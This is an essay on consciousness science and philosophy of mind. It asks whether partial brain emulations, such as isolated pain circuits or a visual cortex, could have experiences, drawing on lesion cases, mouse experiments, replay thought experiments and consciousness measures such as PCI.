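Someone who touches a hot stove senses the location and intensity of the heat, finds it unpleasant, and pulls their hand away. These are separate parts of a reaction to injury. Only the unpleasantness is valence, so it matters most to whether a pain circuit running alone could suffer.

Pain asymbolia separates the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness. People with the condition say they feel pain, but it does not distress them, and they may not try to escape it. In 1965 Norman Geschwind suggested that damage to the insula, a region of cortex folded beneath the side of the brain, could cause this by disconnecting areas that register touch from areas involved in emotion. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) reviews the evidence. A 1988 study found asymbolia in six stroke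 patients with damage to the insula on one side, but the damage often extended into neighbouring areas, and no later study has reproduced the finding.

*An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain* (Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that impairing the somatosensory cortex, which registers touch and temperature, makes a painful stimulus harder to locate and its intensity harder to describe, but no less unpleasant. An emulation might therefore suffer without feeling anything like a pain in a particular place.

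Surgeons have tried to exploit this separation by making small cuts in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, to treat chronic pain. Afterwards, many patients still felt pain but were less anxious about it. The early studies were poorly controlled, though. In the only two that measured responses to painful heat or cold, patients rated the stimuli as more intense and more unpleasant after surgery than before.

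### The search for a pain area

Electrical stimulation of the cortex rarely causes pain, which suggests that the cortex has no compact pain centre. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* reports an analysis of 4,160 stimulations in 164 patients with epilepsy, of which only 60 (1.4%) caused pain. According to *The Perception and Endogenous Modulation of Pain*, stimulating the primary somatosensory cortex produces tingling or a change in temperature but not pain, while stimulating the back two-thirds of the insula can produce burning, stinging or cramping. *The Role of the Insular Cortex in Pain* adds that the secondary somatosensory cortex is the only other cortical area where stimulation has caused pain, and that activity in the insula increases with the amount of pain people report.

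This evidence makes the insula look like the best candidate for a cortical pain area, but the case of a man known as Roger shows why that is not enough. When he was 28, a viral infection destroyed 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala, a structure deep in each temporal lobe that is involved in fear and other emotions. Feinstein and colleagues tested him at age 55. They put one of his hands into circulating water at 0 °C on four days, and into warm water for comparison, without letting him see which was which.

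Roger rated the cold water 10 out of 10 in three of the four trials and 8.7 in the other. He grimaced, shouted and sweated, and his heart beat faster. He pulled his hand out after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. The warm water caused none of these reactions. Roger's pain was plainly not reduced, but the comparison cannot show exactly how unusual it was, because most of the men were much younger than him. Feinstein and colleagues suggest that the missing regions normally help to control pain rather than make it hurt.

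Roger had lived with the damage for 27 years, so other parts of his brain may have taken over the work of the lost regions. Feinstein and colleagues reply that if other regions could do so, the lost ones were not necessary for pain. That is true of brains that have time to adapt, but it does not show what would happen if someone deleted the same regions from an emulation and ran it immediately.

Nobody knows which of Roger's remaining structures produce his pain. The researchers tried to find out with functional MRI, but he could not keep still while in pain. The brainstem and thalamus are the most obvious candidates because nearly all pain signals pass through them and both are largely intact. His primary somatosensory cortex also survived on both sides, as did his left secondary somatosensory cortex and some tissue next to the left anterior cingulate.

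### Silencing unpleasantness in mice

Experiments on mice can target particular cells instead of whole regions. Corder and colleagues used miniature microscopes to watch neurons in the basolateral amygdala of freely moving mice. About 24% of the active neurons responded to painful heat, cold or pin pricks. About 6% of all the neurons they recorded responded to these painful stimuli but not to bitter tastes, loud noises or the other unpleasant stimuli they tested.

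To find out what these neurons do, the researchers engineered mice in which any cell active during pin pricks would produce a receptor for a particular drug, which they later gave the mice to silence those cells. The mice still noticed painful stimuli and jerked their paws away, but they attended less to the paw afterwards and tried to escape less often. On a track that was painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other, they visited the ends more often and stayed there longer. Their anxiety and their preference for sugar water over plain water did not change, so the drug had not made them indifferent to everything. In mice with nerve injuries, for which even moderate cold is painful, silencing similar cells almost eliminated the preference for a warmer floor.

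Corder and colleagues conclude that the cells encode the unpleasantness of pain. Their results fit that conclusion, but the cells might instead turn an unpleasant feeling into an effort to escape. If so, the mice whose cells were silenced still hurt but did less about it. Roger's case also casts doubt on the conclusion, because he has no amygdala and finds ice water extremely unpleasant. Mice may differ from people, or a human brain may come to produce the feeling in another way after years of adjustment. In either case, silencing the cells cannot show that their activity alone would be enough to produce unpleasantness. Corder and colleagues themselves write that this activity "cannot account for the instantiation of the entire pain experience".

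Other cells with a similar role lie outside the amygdala. *Distinct parafascicular neuronal ensembles mediate the sensory and affective dimensions* (2026) found two groups of neurons in a nucleus of the mouse thalamus, one involved in sensing facial pain and the other in the anxiety that accompanies it. The anxiety group and the parabrachial nucleus, in the brainstem, excite each other in a loop that sustains the emotional side of the pain. Case C, the mouse pain circuits running alone, would be incomplete without such loops. Leaving out the amygdala might not make case C safe, because unpleasantness could depend on the remaining parts.

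### A pain pathway in a dish

In 2025 Sergiu Pasca's team at Stanford University built a simple biological version of something like case C. *By re-creating neural pathway in dish* (Goldman, 2025) explains that the researchers turned skin cells from volunteers into stem cells and grew them into four kinds of organoid. These resembled the sensory neurons outside the spinal cord, the part of the spinal cord that receives their signals, the thalamus and the somatosensory cortex. The researchers placed the organoids in a row, and within about 100 days they fused into a chain, or assembloid, about a centimetre long. It had nearly 4 million cells, compared with about 170 billion in an adult brain.

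Waves of activity began to travel along the chain in the right order without any stimulation. Applying capsaicin, the chemical that makes chilli peppers burn, to the sensory organoid set off new waves that reached the cortical organoid. *Human assembloid model of the ascending neural sensory pathway* also reports tests of the gene for NaV1.7, a sodium channel. People without a working version of this channel cannot feel pain, and people with an overactive version can have extreme pain. Assembloids with an overactive version showed excessive synchrony between their parts. In assembloids without a working version, the sensory neurons still fired, but activity in the rest of the chain was no longer coordinated with them.

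Pasca says the assembloids do not feel pain because they only transmit signals, which other brain centres must process before anything becomes unpleasant. He said in NHPR's *Pain pathway in a dish could aid search for new analgesic drugs* (2025) that the model can detect a painful stimulus but has no emotional response to it. The same article notes that people have two major pathways carrying pain signals to the brain and the model has only one. In The Scientist's *Neural assembloids recreate a key pain sensing circuit in a dish*, the pain researcher Kirsty Bannister agrees that the assembloid cannot model the experience of pain, and would like a version that includes the pathway through which the brain acts on the spinal cord.

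Pasca's conclusion is probably right, but Roger's case weakens the reason Pasca gives. Textbooks usually attribute the missing emotion to the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala, but Roger feels pain with almost none of that tissue. The assembloid also has rough counterparts of the thalamus and somatosensory cortex, two structures that might explain his pain. Better reasons for doubt, especially the missing brainstem and the immature cells, apply to other organoids too.

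### "Liking" and "wanting"

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach divide reward into "liking", "wanting" and learning. "Liking" is the brain's reaction to how pleasant something is, and "wanting" is the motivation to get it. The quotation marks distinguish these processes, which may be unconscious, from ordinary liking and desire. *Can they Feel?*, which asks whether unresponsive patients could feel pleasure, notes that "liking" and "wanting" usually occur together but depend on different mechanisms.

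"Wanting" depends on a large and robust system that uses dopamine. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the circuit for "liking" as small and easily disrupted, which may be one reason why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. Someone who emulated the dopamine system and saw the model pursue rewards would therefore have little evidence that it enjoyed them.

Researchers measure "liking" in animals mainly from their faces. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes the test. Jacob Steiner first used it with human infants in the early 1970s, and Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren adapted it for rats. A rat sticks out its tongue and licks its paws when sugar solution enters its mouth, but gapes, rubs its chin and washes its face when the solution is bitter. Chimpanzees, horses and human babies react similarly.

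Small areas of the rat brain, known as hedonic hotspots, can increase reactions to sugar. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, list five that were already known: parts of the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum (both deep in the forebrain), parts of the orbitofrontal cortex and the insula, and the parabrachial nucleus in the brainstem. They then tested the olfactory tubercle, an area at the base of the forebrain that receives smell signals.

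The researchers injected each rat with one of three drugs or an inactive solution, and 25 minutes later ran weak sugar water into its mouth for a minute. They counted its reactions from video.

| Injection into the inner part of the olfactory tubercle | "Liking" reactions, compared with the inactive solution |
|---|---|
| DAMGO, which acts like an opioid | 173% |
| Orexin, a natural chemical messenger linked to appetite | 183% |
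| Muscimol, which inhibits neurons | 198% |

None of the drugs increased the reactions when injected into the outer part of the tubercle, and DAMGO cut them to 61%. The most effective injections acted very locally. DAMGO changed activity in less than a tenth of a cubic millimetre around the needle.

But the drugs had no visible effect until the animals tasted sugar, so the hotspot amplified a reaction to taste without producing it by itself. Murata and Berridge also saw signs of increased activity in two other hotspots after injecting DAMGO, and suggest that the whole network may act as a unit. The evidence for this is weak, because neither increase remained significant after they corrected for the number of regions examined. Damage outside the known hotspots can also weaken reactions to sugar. In *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion*, rats with damage to the subthalamic nucleus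 reacted less to sugar but showed as many signs of disgust as other rats.

The link between these reactions and felt pleasure is uncertain. In 1978 Grill and Norgren reported that rats still stuck out their tongues for sugar and gaped at bitter tastes after surgeons had disconnected the forebrain from the brainstem. Steiner had seen similar expressions in newborn babies with anencephaly, who lack most of the forebrain. The brainstem can therefore produce the whole expression without five of the six hotspots. If these rats and babies felt nothing, a "liking" expression can occur without felt pleasure. Anyone who agrees with Merker that the brainstem can support consciousness may think they did feel something, but we can't tell from their expressions alone.

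This also complicates the results from intact rats. A drug in the forebrain might make sugar more pleasant, or it might only strengthen the signals to the brainstem that move the tongue. People can say how pleasant something is, and *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports that activity in the human orbitofrontal cortex tracks their answers. But the region whose activity best tracks pleasure may not cause it, and most of the evidence about causes comes from rodents.

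### What a minimal extract would contain

No small part of the brain is known to be enough on its own to produce the experience of sight, pain or pleasure. The evidence better fits the view that each experience needs the general mechanisms of consciousness, such as suitable arousal and perhaps loops through the thalamus, as well as mechanisms more specific to that experience.

| Experience | What it appears able to survive losing | Most plausible specific parts |
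|---|---|---|
| Seeing a flash | The eyes, and possibly the primary visual cortex if blindsight is degraded vision | Early visual areas, with patterned input |
| Seeing a face | The eyes | The same, plus face-selective areas |
| Unpleasantness of pain | Most of the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala, at least after long recovery | Uncertain, but probably brainstem and thalamic pain circuits |
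| Pleasure of a sweet taste | Unknown, since only the facial reaction has been tested | Taste pathways and several connected hotspots |

Sight is the easiest of the three to divide up. Stimulating one place in the visual cortex changes a particular part of what someone sees, and moving the electrode by a centimetre can remove the effect. An emulator could plausibly preserve flashes of light while leaving out faces. The brain has no comparable map for the unpleasantness of pain, and Roger's recovery suggests that it has several ways to produce it. Small regions seem to have large effects on pleasure, but those effects depend on a stimulus and on connections to other regions.

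The parts specific to one kind of experience may also overlap with the general machinery. The parabrachial nucleus belongs to the loop that sustains the emotional side of pain in mice, and it is also one of the rat's hedonic hotspots. It lies in the upper pons, close to the area where damage causes coma, and helps keep the cortex awake. Someone who added a working upper brainstem to an emulated visual cortex only to keep it awake could also add some of the circuits for pain and pleasure.

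## Whether recorded activity could stand in for missing parts

An emulator could keep a visual cortex awake without a working brainstem by feeding the cortex copies of the signals a brainstem would have sent. Any part extracted from a brain needs such surrogate input. A program can generate the signals live, in response to what the part does, or play them from a recording. Live input requires at least a rough model of the missing regions, while a recording requires only storage. To save more work, an emulator could also play back the activity of other regions, or even of every neuron. It is unclear how much of a brain's activity could come from a recording before the experience disappeared.

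### Replaying a whole brain

In 2022 Gidon, Aru and Larkum, in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, described a thought experiment about the extreme case. It tests the hypothesis that the firing of neurons causes experience, and it has four stages:

1. A woman sees a green light and presses a button to report it. Researchers record every spike of every neuron in her brain.
2. They play the recording back into the same neurons. Each neuron has a voltage clamp, a device that injects current to hold a cell's voltage at a chosen value. The clamp makes the neuron fire at the recorded times, whatever signals it receives from other neurons.
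3. They block every synapse in the brain and play the recording again.
4. They cut out the visual cortex and play the recording into both pieces. They then keep dividing the brain until its neurons lie scattered, each still firing on time.

Laboratories already use voltage clamps on single neurons. When researchers replayed a recorded spike in a squid's giant synapse, the receiving cell responded almost exactly as it had to the natural spike.

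The woman presses the button during the replay, even with her synapses blocked, because the recording also drives the neurons that move her finger. The button press is therefore not evidence that she sees green.

Chalmers's replacement argument changes the material of neurons but keeps the causal relations between them, whereas this experiment does the reverse. By the second stage, no neuron affects whether another one fires. If the woman still sees green at that stage, it is hard to explain why blocking or cutting connections that no longer affect any neuron's firing would make a difference. But anyone who accepts every stage has to accept that scattered neurons can see green. The argument would also work if the researchers recorded and replayed other processes, such as changes in calcium levels or transmitter release.

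Gidon and colleagues ask where each theory would say that the experience stops.

| Theory | When experience stops | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | At the first replay | The clamps prevent neurons from affecting one another's firing |
| Electromagnetic field theories | When surgeons remove the visual cortex | The brain's electromagnetic field changes |
| Recurrent processing, global workspace, higher-order | Possibly never | The replay reproduces the activity they describe |
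| Dendritic integration | No clear answer | The theory does not say whether dendrites matter beyond the spikes they help to produce |
| Searle's biological naturalism | No clear answer | It does not specify which biological powers are needed |

The third row is open to dispute. During the replay, later visual areas still send signals back to earlier ones, but those signals do not affect how the earlier areas fire. A supporter of recurrent processing theory could say that the theory always required this influence as well as the firing. Gidon and colleagues suspect that such additions would be ad hoc. That seems too harsh here, but experiments on intact brains do little to settle whether the influence is needed, because it and the firing normally occur together.

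They also compare the brain with other organs. A heart would still pump blood if a device drove its muscle cells from a recording, so they ask why a replayed brain should not produce experience. But pumping is something a heart does to blood. Experience may instead consist partly of the neurons' effects on one another, in which case a replay would leave out that part.

### Zuboff's divided brain

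The thought experiment updates Zuboff's 1981 short story *The Story of a Brain*, in which scientists keep a man's brain in a bath and stimulate it to give him pleasant experiences. After an accident splits the brain in two, they fit each half with an "impulse cartridge", which plays the signals the other half would have sent. Since neither half now depends on the other, the scientists put them in different laboratories and see no need to run them on the same day.

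Over the next ten centuries, their successors divide the brain until each neuron has its own bath and cartridge. One of them realises that, if position, connection and timing do not matter, a single neuron of each type firing once would be enough for every possible experience. Ordinary brains already produce all the firing required. Anyone's experiences might then exist without the world they seem to show, including the experiences that led people to believe in neurons.

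One character, Cassander, keeps objecting that closeness or causal connection might be essential to experience. The others ask how a neuron could know where its signals came from. Their question shows only that the source of a signal makes no difference to a single neuron. Experience might still depend on relations between neurons, which no neuron has to detect.

The early part of the story is the most relevant to partial emulation. At first, the cartridges supply only the signals that cross the cut, and the neurons within each half still drive one another. By the end, cartridges supply every signal.

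### Maudlin's Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, replies to Zuboff that a scattered brain no longer runs the same program. Running a program requires many counterfactuals, or statements about what would have happened in other circumstances, to be true. In an intact brain, for example, neuron B might not have fired if neuron A had not, but with cartridges B would have fired anyway.

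Maudlin then argues that this requirement causes trouble for the view that running the right program is enough for experience. He imagines a machine called Klara that runs a program supposed to produce a toothache. It stores each bit of data in a water trough, which is either full or empty. A second machine, Olympia, reproduces one particular run:

1. The builder notes which troughs Klara used in that run, and places them in a row in the order of use.
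2. An arm moves along the row, filling or emptying the troughs as Klara did. It ignores what the troughs contain, so it is only replaying the run.
3. At each trough, the builder adds a copy of Klara, frozen at that step of the program. If the trough's contents differ from those in the original run, a float releases the copy, which takes over from the arm.

If Olympia starts with the original data, no float moves and every copy stays frozen. With other data, a copy would take over and do what Klara would have done. Olympia therefore runs Klara's program on the original data, although the arm carries out every step.

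Maudlin uses Olympia to show that three claims are inconsistent:

- Running the right program is sufficient for the toothache.
- Running some non-trivial program is necessary for it.
- Whether a system has an experience at a given time depends only on its physical activity at that time.

The first claim implies that Olympia has a toothache. Without the frozen copies, the arm runs no interesting program, so the second claim implies that there is no toothache. But the arm moves in exactly the same way with or without the copies, so the third claim implies that removing them makes no difference.

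A much smaller change would be enough, such as hanging a thin piece of metal between the gears of each frozen copy, touching nothing, so that the copy would jam if released. Maudlin gives a similar example for the brain. He finds it implausible that cutting a synapse could end an experience if the synapse plays no part in the activity during it. He therefore rejects the first claim and argues that the active causal connections matter too. This leaves open whether a silicon brain could be conscious.

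### A clamp that does nothing

*Does neural computation feel like something?*, the 2025 sequel to the replay experiment, raises the same problem as Olympia, but with a standard laboratory technique instead of a very strange machine. Gidon, Aru and Larkum simulated five neurons that respond to coloured light. They do not claim that so few neurons have experiences, and they invite readers to substitute any computation they think is sufficient for experience.

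An example with three neurons shows the idea. Neuron a fires in blue or green light, and neuron b fires in red or green light. Neuron c fires only if both a and b do. Researchers record all three in green light, then put a voltage clamp on each neuron to reproduce its recorded activity. Each clamp injects current only if its neuron departs from the recording.

| Light | Clamps off | Clamps on | Neurons that need current |
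|---|---|---|---|
| Green (actual) | a, b and c fire | a, b and c fire | None |
| Red (counterfactual) | Only b fires | a, b and c fire | a |
| Blue (counterfactual) | Only a fires | a, b and c fire | b |
| No light (counterfactual) | None fire | a, b and c fire | a and b |

With the clamps off, the pattern of firing shows which of the four conditions is present, which is 2 bits of information if all four are equally likely. The pattern is always the same with the clamps on, so it gives no information about the light.

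Now suppose the clamps are on and the light is green. The clamps inject no current, and a and b make c fire through their synapses, as they would without the clamps. The clamps change only what would have happened in other light. But a functionalist who defines a computation by its responses to all possible inputs must say that the network no longer performs the original computation. If that computation produced the experience of green, switching on the idle clamps would alter or end the experience.

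According to integrated information theory, the clamps would greatly reduce Φ even when idle, so the theory has the same counterintuitive result. Its supporters may find this easier to accept because, as *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) explains, they think consciousness depends on a system's causal nature, not on what it does.

### Replies to the replay arguments

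Functionalists can accept that it matters how a system would have responded to inputs it never received. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) agree with Chalmers that a system must do more than match a single run of a computation to implement it. On this view, Zuboff's scattered brain does not implement the original brain's computation.

They also require the states of the computation to be real causal distinctions in the system, not groupings chosen by an observer. Olympia may not meet this requirement, because Maudlin counts the arm passing a trough and a released copy of Klara reaching a certain setting as the same state, although they have little in common physically. But the requirement does not help with the clamps, which act on ordinary neurons.

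Anaesthesia may give some support to the idea that unused responses matter. Campero and colleagues discuss the philosopher Colin Klein's suggestion that anaesthetics may block mechanisms that would otherwise have become active. Klein's chapter *Computation, consciousness, and "computation and consciousness"* notes that even xenon, a chemically inert gas, can remove consciousness, and that scientists do not fully understand how inhaled anaesthetics work. However, anaesthetics also change actual brain activity, so they do not isolate the effect of unused responses.

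Other replies focus more on what happens during the run. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, argues that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) reports Klein's objection that Olympia relies on the results of an earlier computation, and so is not the sort of computation that could produce consciousness. A recording of brain activity also contains earlier results.

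*The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) argues that a computer that would go wrong if given different data can still perform a computation, perhaps one sufficient for consciousness, as long as it checks at each step whether it has gone off course, but that a machine that only replays the right activity does not perform the computation. If so, cutting an unused synapse need not end an experience, because the remaining neurons still respond to one another.

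If experience requires neurons to affect one another, it stops when the clamps force them all to fire, but not when the clamps are idle. The sequel discusses a similar case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A device in Jones's brain would make him commit an immoral act if he changed his mind, but he commits the act without its intervention. Frankfurt holds him responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. Likewise, an idle clamp need not undo the influence of a and b on c. This is the most plausible of the replies, although it means giving up the claim that experience depends on the program alone.

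The replay arguments do not count against the claim that a faithful emulation of a whole brain would have experiences, because such an emulation preserves both the influences between neurons and how the neurons would respond to other inputs.

A final reply is that intuitions about such cases are unreliable. Maudlin accepts that a computer could take a thousand years over each step, with its parts scattered in between, and sees no way to turn the strangeness of this into an objection. SelfAwarePatterns' *How much can we change the causality of the brain* reports an informal Twitter poll by Anna Schapiro about someone who sees themselves waving in a mirror. Asked whether the person would still have the experience, respondents said yes as follows:

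- 70% if researchers replayed the activity
- 28% if they also blocked the synapses
- 24% if they also sent the neurons to laboratories around the world
- 11% if the neurons then fired in the wrong order.

The biggest fall came when the researchers blocked the synapses, which does not change the firing. Some respondents may have thought that synapses contribute in another way, for example by storing memories. The poll is a reason to distrust intuitions about scattered brains, but it does not answer Zuboff's objection that dropping every condition on how neurons are related would undermine the evidence for the theory.

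### Recorded and live input to a partial emulation

Where the recording enters matters most for a partial emulation. The sequel contrasts replay inside the cortex with wearing green glasses, which make everything look green but still let the cortex process what it receives. Case B, the mouse visual cortex running on recorded signals, is like the glasses because its neurons still affect one another and would have responded differently to other input. The replay arguments therefore give little reason to deny that it sees.

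The table assumes that the extracted part would be sufficient for an experience if it received suitable input.

| What experience depends on | Every neuron forced to fire | Recorded input at the border | Live input at the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern of firing | Experience | Experience | Experience |
| Neurons actually affecting one another | No experience | Experience, unless a necessary loop runs through a missing part | Experience, if the program can complete any necessary loop |
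| How neurons would respond to other inputs | No experience | Experience, unless the missing part's other responses matter | Experience, if the program would respond as the missing part would have |

The loop between the thalamus and cortex is the most serious problem for case B. Suppose researchers prune a complete emulation down to its visual cortex, restart the cortex from the same state and play in the signals recorded during the full run. If the program is deterministic, the cortex will behave exactly as before, and each recorded signal will be the one a live thalamus would have sent. But unlike an idle clamp, which leaves every loop working, the recording replaces half of this loop, so the cortex no longer has any effect on the signals it receives.

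A recording of a living mouse's thalamus would soon match the emulated cortex less well. As the cortex's activity diverged from the original's, the recording would contain replies to signals that the emulation had never sent. A program that responded to the emulated cortex as it ran would avoid this mismatch, although a crude one might respond wrongly in unfamiliar situations.

When an emulation is run twice with the same inputs, the computer works out every step again, so the second run is not a replay. But a programmer might save computing time by storing a region's activity and copying it into later runs. If experience requires neurons to affect one another, that region would then only supply signals to other regions.

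Implants for blind people might provide some evidence, because their electrodes force some neurons in the visual cortex to fire. Gidon and colleagues point out that if the neurons' effects on one another matter, controlling too large an area could weaken the experience instead of sharpening it. Patients might be able to report this, because the implant would not control the rest of the brain. Current implants can precisely stimulate only a limited number of neurons, so nobody knows whether there is a size beyond which the experience would weaken.

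Case C, the mouse pain circuits connected to a small program, receives live input, so its activity is not just a recording of pain. A laboratory might try to prevent suffering by replaying stored activity into every neuron of the circuits. This would work if pain requires neurons to affect one another, but not if the right pattern of firing is enough.

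## How a partial emulation could be tested for experience

A laboratory running case C, the mouse pain circuits connected to a small program, would not observe any squealing or limping. The circuits might still feel pain, because removing the parts of a brain that report and act does not necessarily remove the experience. A programmer could train a decoder to turn the circuits' activity into a convincing squeal, but this would not show that they feel pain, because the digital sphinx showed that a trained decoder can produce realistic behaviour from the wrong brain.

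Doctors face a similar difficulty with patients whose injuries may block both sensation and movement. According to the expert review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, doctors can infer consciousness in such patients only from the brain's internal activity.

### The perturbational complexity index

The best-tested way to do this is the perturbational complexity index, or PCI, which Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) introduced in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. They started from the idea that in a conscious brain, many areas influence one another but do not all do the same thing. Calculating the index takes four steps:

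1. Researchers send a magnetic pulse through the skull into the cortex and record the first 300 milliseconds of the response with electrodes on the scalp. They average the responses to about 150 pulses or more.
2. They estimate where in the cortex the activity arose and build a grid, S, with a row for each place and a column for each moment. An entry is 1 if the pulse caused significant activity there at that moment, and 0 if it did not.
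3. They compress the grid with the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which shortens data by finding repeated patterns.
4. They divide the result by the grid's entropy, which depends on its shares of 0s and 1s.

PCI = LZ(S) / H(S),  where H(S) = −p₀ log₂ p₀ − p₁ log₂ p₁

Here p₀ and p₁ are the shares of 0s and 1s. LZ(S) is roughly the number of bits per entry that the compressed grid takes up, and H(S) is the number it would take up if the same 0s and 1s were scattered at random. If 10% of the entries are 1, H(S) is about 0.47. A grid that compresses to 0.24 bits per entry then has a PCI of about 0.51, and one that compresses to 0.1 has a PCI of about 0.21.

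A response can have a low PCI because it stays in one place or because it is the same everywhere. In one volunteer in dreamless sleep, a weak pulse caused a brief local response, with a PCI of 0.21. A stronger pulse set off a wave across much of the cortex, but the response was so uniform that the PCI was only 0.23. When the volunteer was awake, the weak pulse produced a PCI of 0.51.

| State | Range of PCI |
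|---|---|
| Awake, 32 healthy people | 0.44–0.67 |
| Dreamless sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Deep sedation or anaesthesia, three drugs | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state, 6 patients | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state, 6 patients | 0.32–0.49 |
| Locked-in syndrome, 2 patients | 0.51–0.62 |

One sleeper scored 0.46 during rapid eye movement sleep and reported a dream on waking. This result is relevant to partial emulations because a dreamer has experiences without responding to the world, as would case B if it has any experiences.

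Casarotto and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, found a cutoff on the index that perfectly separated conscious from unconscious conditions in a reference group. *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (2025) puts the cutoff at 0.31 and the size of the group at 150. The researchers chose the cutoff to fit that group, so results from other patients are a better test. The index detected consciousness in 94.7% of Casarotto's minimally conscious patients, and in 11 of 12 in a replication, *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*.

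In the first study, 9 of 43 patients who showed no sign of awareness also scored above the cutoff, as did 4 of 11 in the second. They may have been conscious but unable to show it, or the index may have been wrong. The index alone cannot settle this, because researchers know its accuracy only for people who can show their awareness or describe it later.

### The index in software

Researchers have calculated versions of the index for computer models. *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* describes a model of 68 regions of human cortex, each reduced to the average activity of one excitatory and one inhibitory population. The researchers gave one region a 50-millisecond pulse and ran the model 60 times in each condition. The index was higher when the settings imitated wakefulness than when they imitated dreamless sleep or either of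 two kinds of anaesthetic. *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics* describes an earlier model, in which the index fell sharply when the researchers strengthened the neurons' tendency to fire less after a burst of activity.

A wake-like score in software is not enough to show experience, because few people would think that 136 averaged populations are awake. *State-dependent brain responsiveness* states that adapted versions of the index "cannot infer consciousness directly". The adapted versions may also separate states less well. *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* reports average scores, on a different scale, of 130 for models fitted to healthy people, 122 for models of minimally conscious patients and 116 for models of unresponsive patients. Scores within each group varied so much that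 the groups overlapped heavily.

A faithful emulation of a whole brain would get nearly the same score as the original, because the index depends only on the activity that the emulation copies. A matching score would confirm that the copying had worked, but it would not show whether a computer can have experiences. Someone who already accepts that it can could use the index to tell whether the emulation was in a wake-like or a sleep-like state. Under integrated information theory, even that distinction would be irrelevant for a conventional computer, because Φ depends on the hardware.

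Researchers also can't assume that the cutoff of 0.31 applies to part of a brain, because it came from scalp recordings of whole human brains. They can calculate complexity for very small systems, as *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures* did for neurons in a dish, but they would need a new cutoff to interpret the result. Even mice need a different scale. In *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice*, a variant of the index averaged 45.5 in awake mice and 16.5 in anaesthetised ones. To find a cutoff for an isolated visual cortex, researchers would need some isolated cortices that they knew were conscious and others that they knew were not, and nobody has a way to tell which are which.

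Emulation makes the measurement much less noisy. Researchers could run the model twice with the same starting state, inputs and random numbers, and add a pulse to only one run. Every later difference between the runs would be an effect of the pulse, so they would not need to average 150 responses. The method would also identify a region that was only playing back a recording, because nothing there would change after the pulse ended.

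### Checklists of indicators

Another approach looks for features that theories of consciousness treat as important, instead of relying on a single number. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues published a list of 14 such indicators for judging AI systems. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), they drew on recurrent processing, global workspace and higher-order theories, predictive processing, and attention schema theory. In predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its own inputs and corrects the errors. In attention schema theory, it keeps a simplified model of its own attention. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) reports that Butlin, Long and colleagues found no existing system with more than a few of the indicators, but thought programmers could build most of them with the techniques of the time.

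The list suits a silent system because a researcher can look for most of the features in its design instead of its behaviour. Researchers building an emulation could go further than most AI developers, since they would know which biological cells each part of the model copied. But the list rests on the working hypothesis that the right computations are enough for consciousness, as *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) points out. Butlin, Long and colleagues argued in 2025 that the method could also cover theories that contradict this hypothesis. *From cacophony to hierarchy* makes a similar extension to theories that emphasise physical causal structure, living bodies or the relation between a body and its surroundings.

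A whole-brain emulation would have every computational indicator that the original brain has, so the list would test little beyond the copy's accuracy. For part of a brain, the number of indicators could be misleading. Case B, the mouse visual cortex running on recorded signals, has recurrent loops but probably no workspace or self-monitor. It would therefore have few of the indicators, even though recurrent processing theory might require only the loops. If someone is 20% confident in that theory, thinks case B satisfies it, and is sure that every rival theory excludes case B, they should put the chance that case B sees at 20%, however many of the 14 indicators come from the rival theories.

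The small-network problem also applies to the list of indicators, because a toy model could have several of them. The problem is less serious for an emulated brain region, because its loops are as rich as those in the animal. A missing indicator is therefore more informative in an emulated region than in a toy model, but only to people who accept the theory behind that indicator.

### Chips and joined hemispheres

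The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a chip test, in which surgeons replace a part of someone's brain that matters for consciousness with a chip, then ask whether anything has changed. If the person reports losing some experience, and every improved chip has the same effect, this is evidence that chips of that kind can't support experience. If the person notices no change, it suggests that they can.

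*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) describes why such reports may not settle the matter. As with Dave and Joe, a chip that processes information exactly as the tissue did leaves the person's reports unchanged, whether or not it contributes to any experience. If the person reports a loss, the chip may have been a poor copy of the tissue. The paper uses the case to criticise the view that only living tissue can be conscious, even when a machine does the same processing. On that view, no experiment could detect consciousness, and scientists would have to infer it from what a system is made of.

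Chip tests could still help researchers decide how detailed an emulation should be. Suppose patients noticed gaps in their vision when a chip treated each neuron as a single point, but not when it modelled the neuron's separate compartments. The extra detail would matter at least for how the brain works and for what people report.

The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe has proposed a more ambitious test, which would join an artificial hemisphere to a living one through an artificial version of the fibres that normally connect the two hemispheres. Each hemisphere normally receives detailed visual signals from only one half of the visual field. If the person saw both halves as one scene, Watanabe would count this as evidence that the artificial hemisphere was contributing visual experience.

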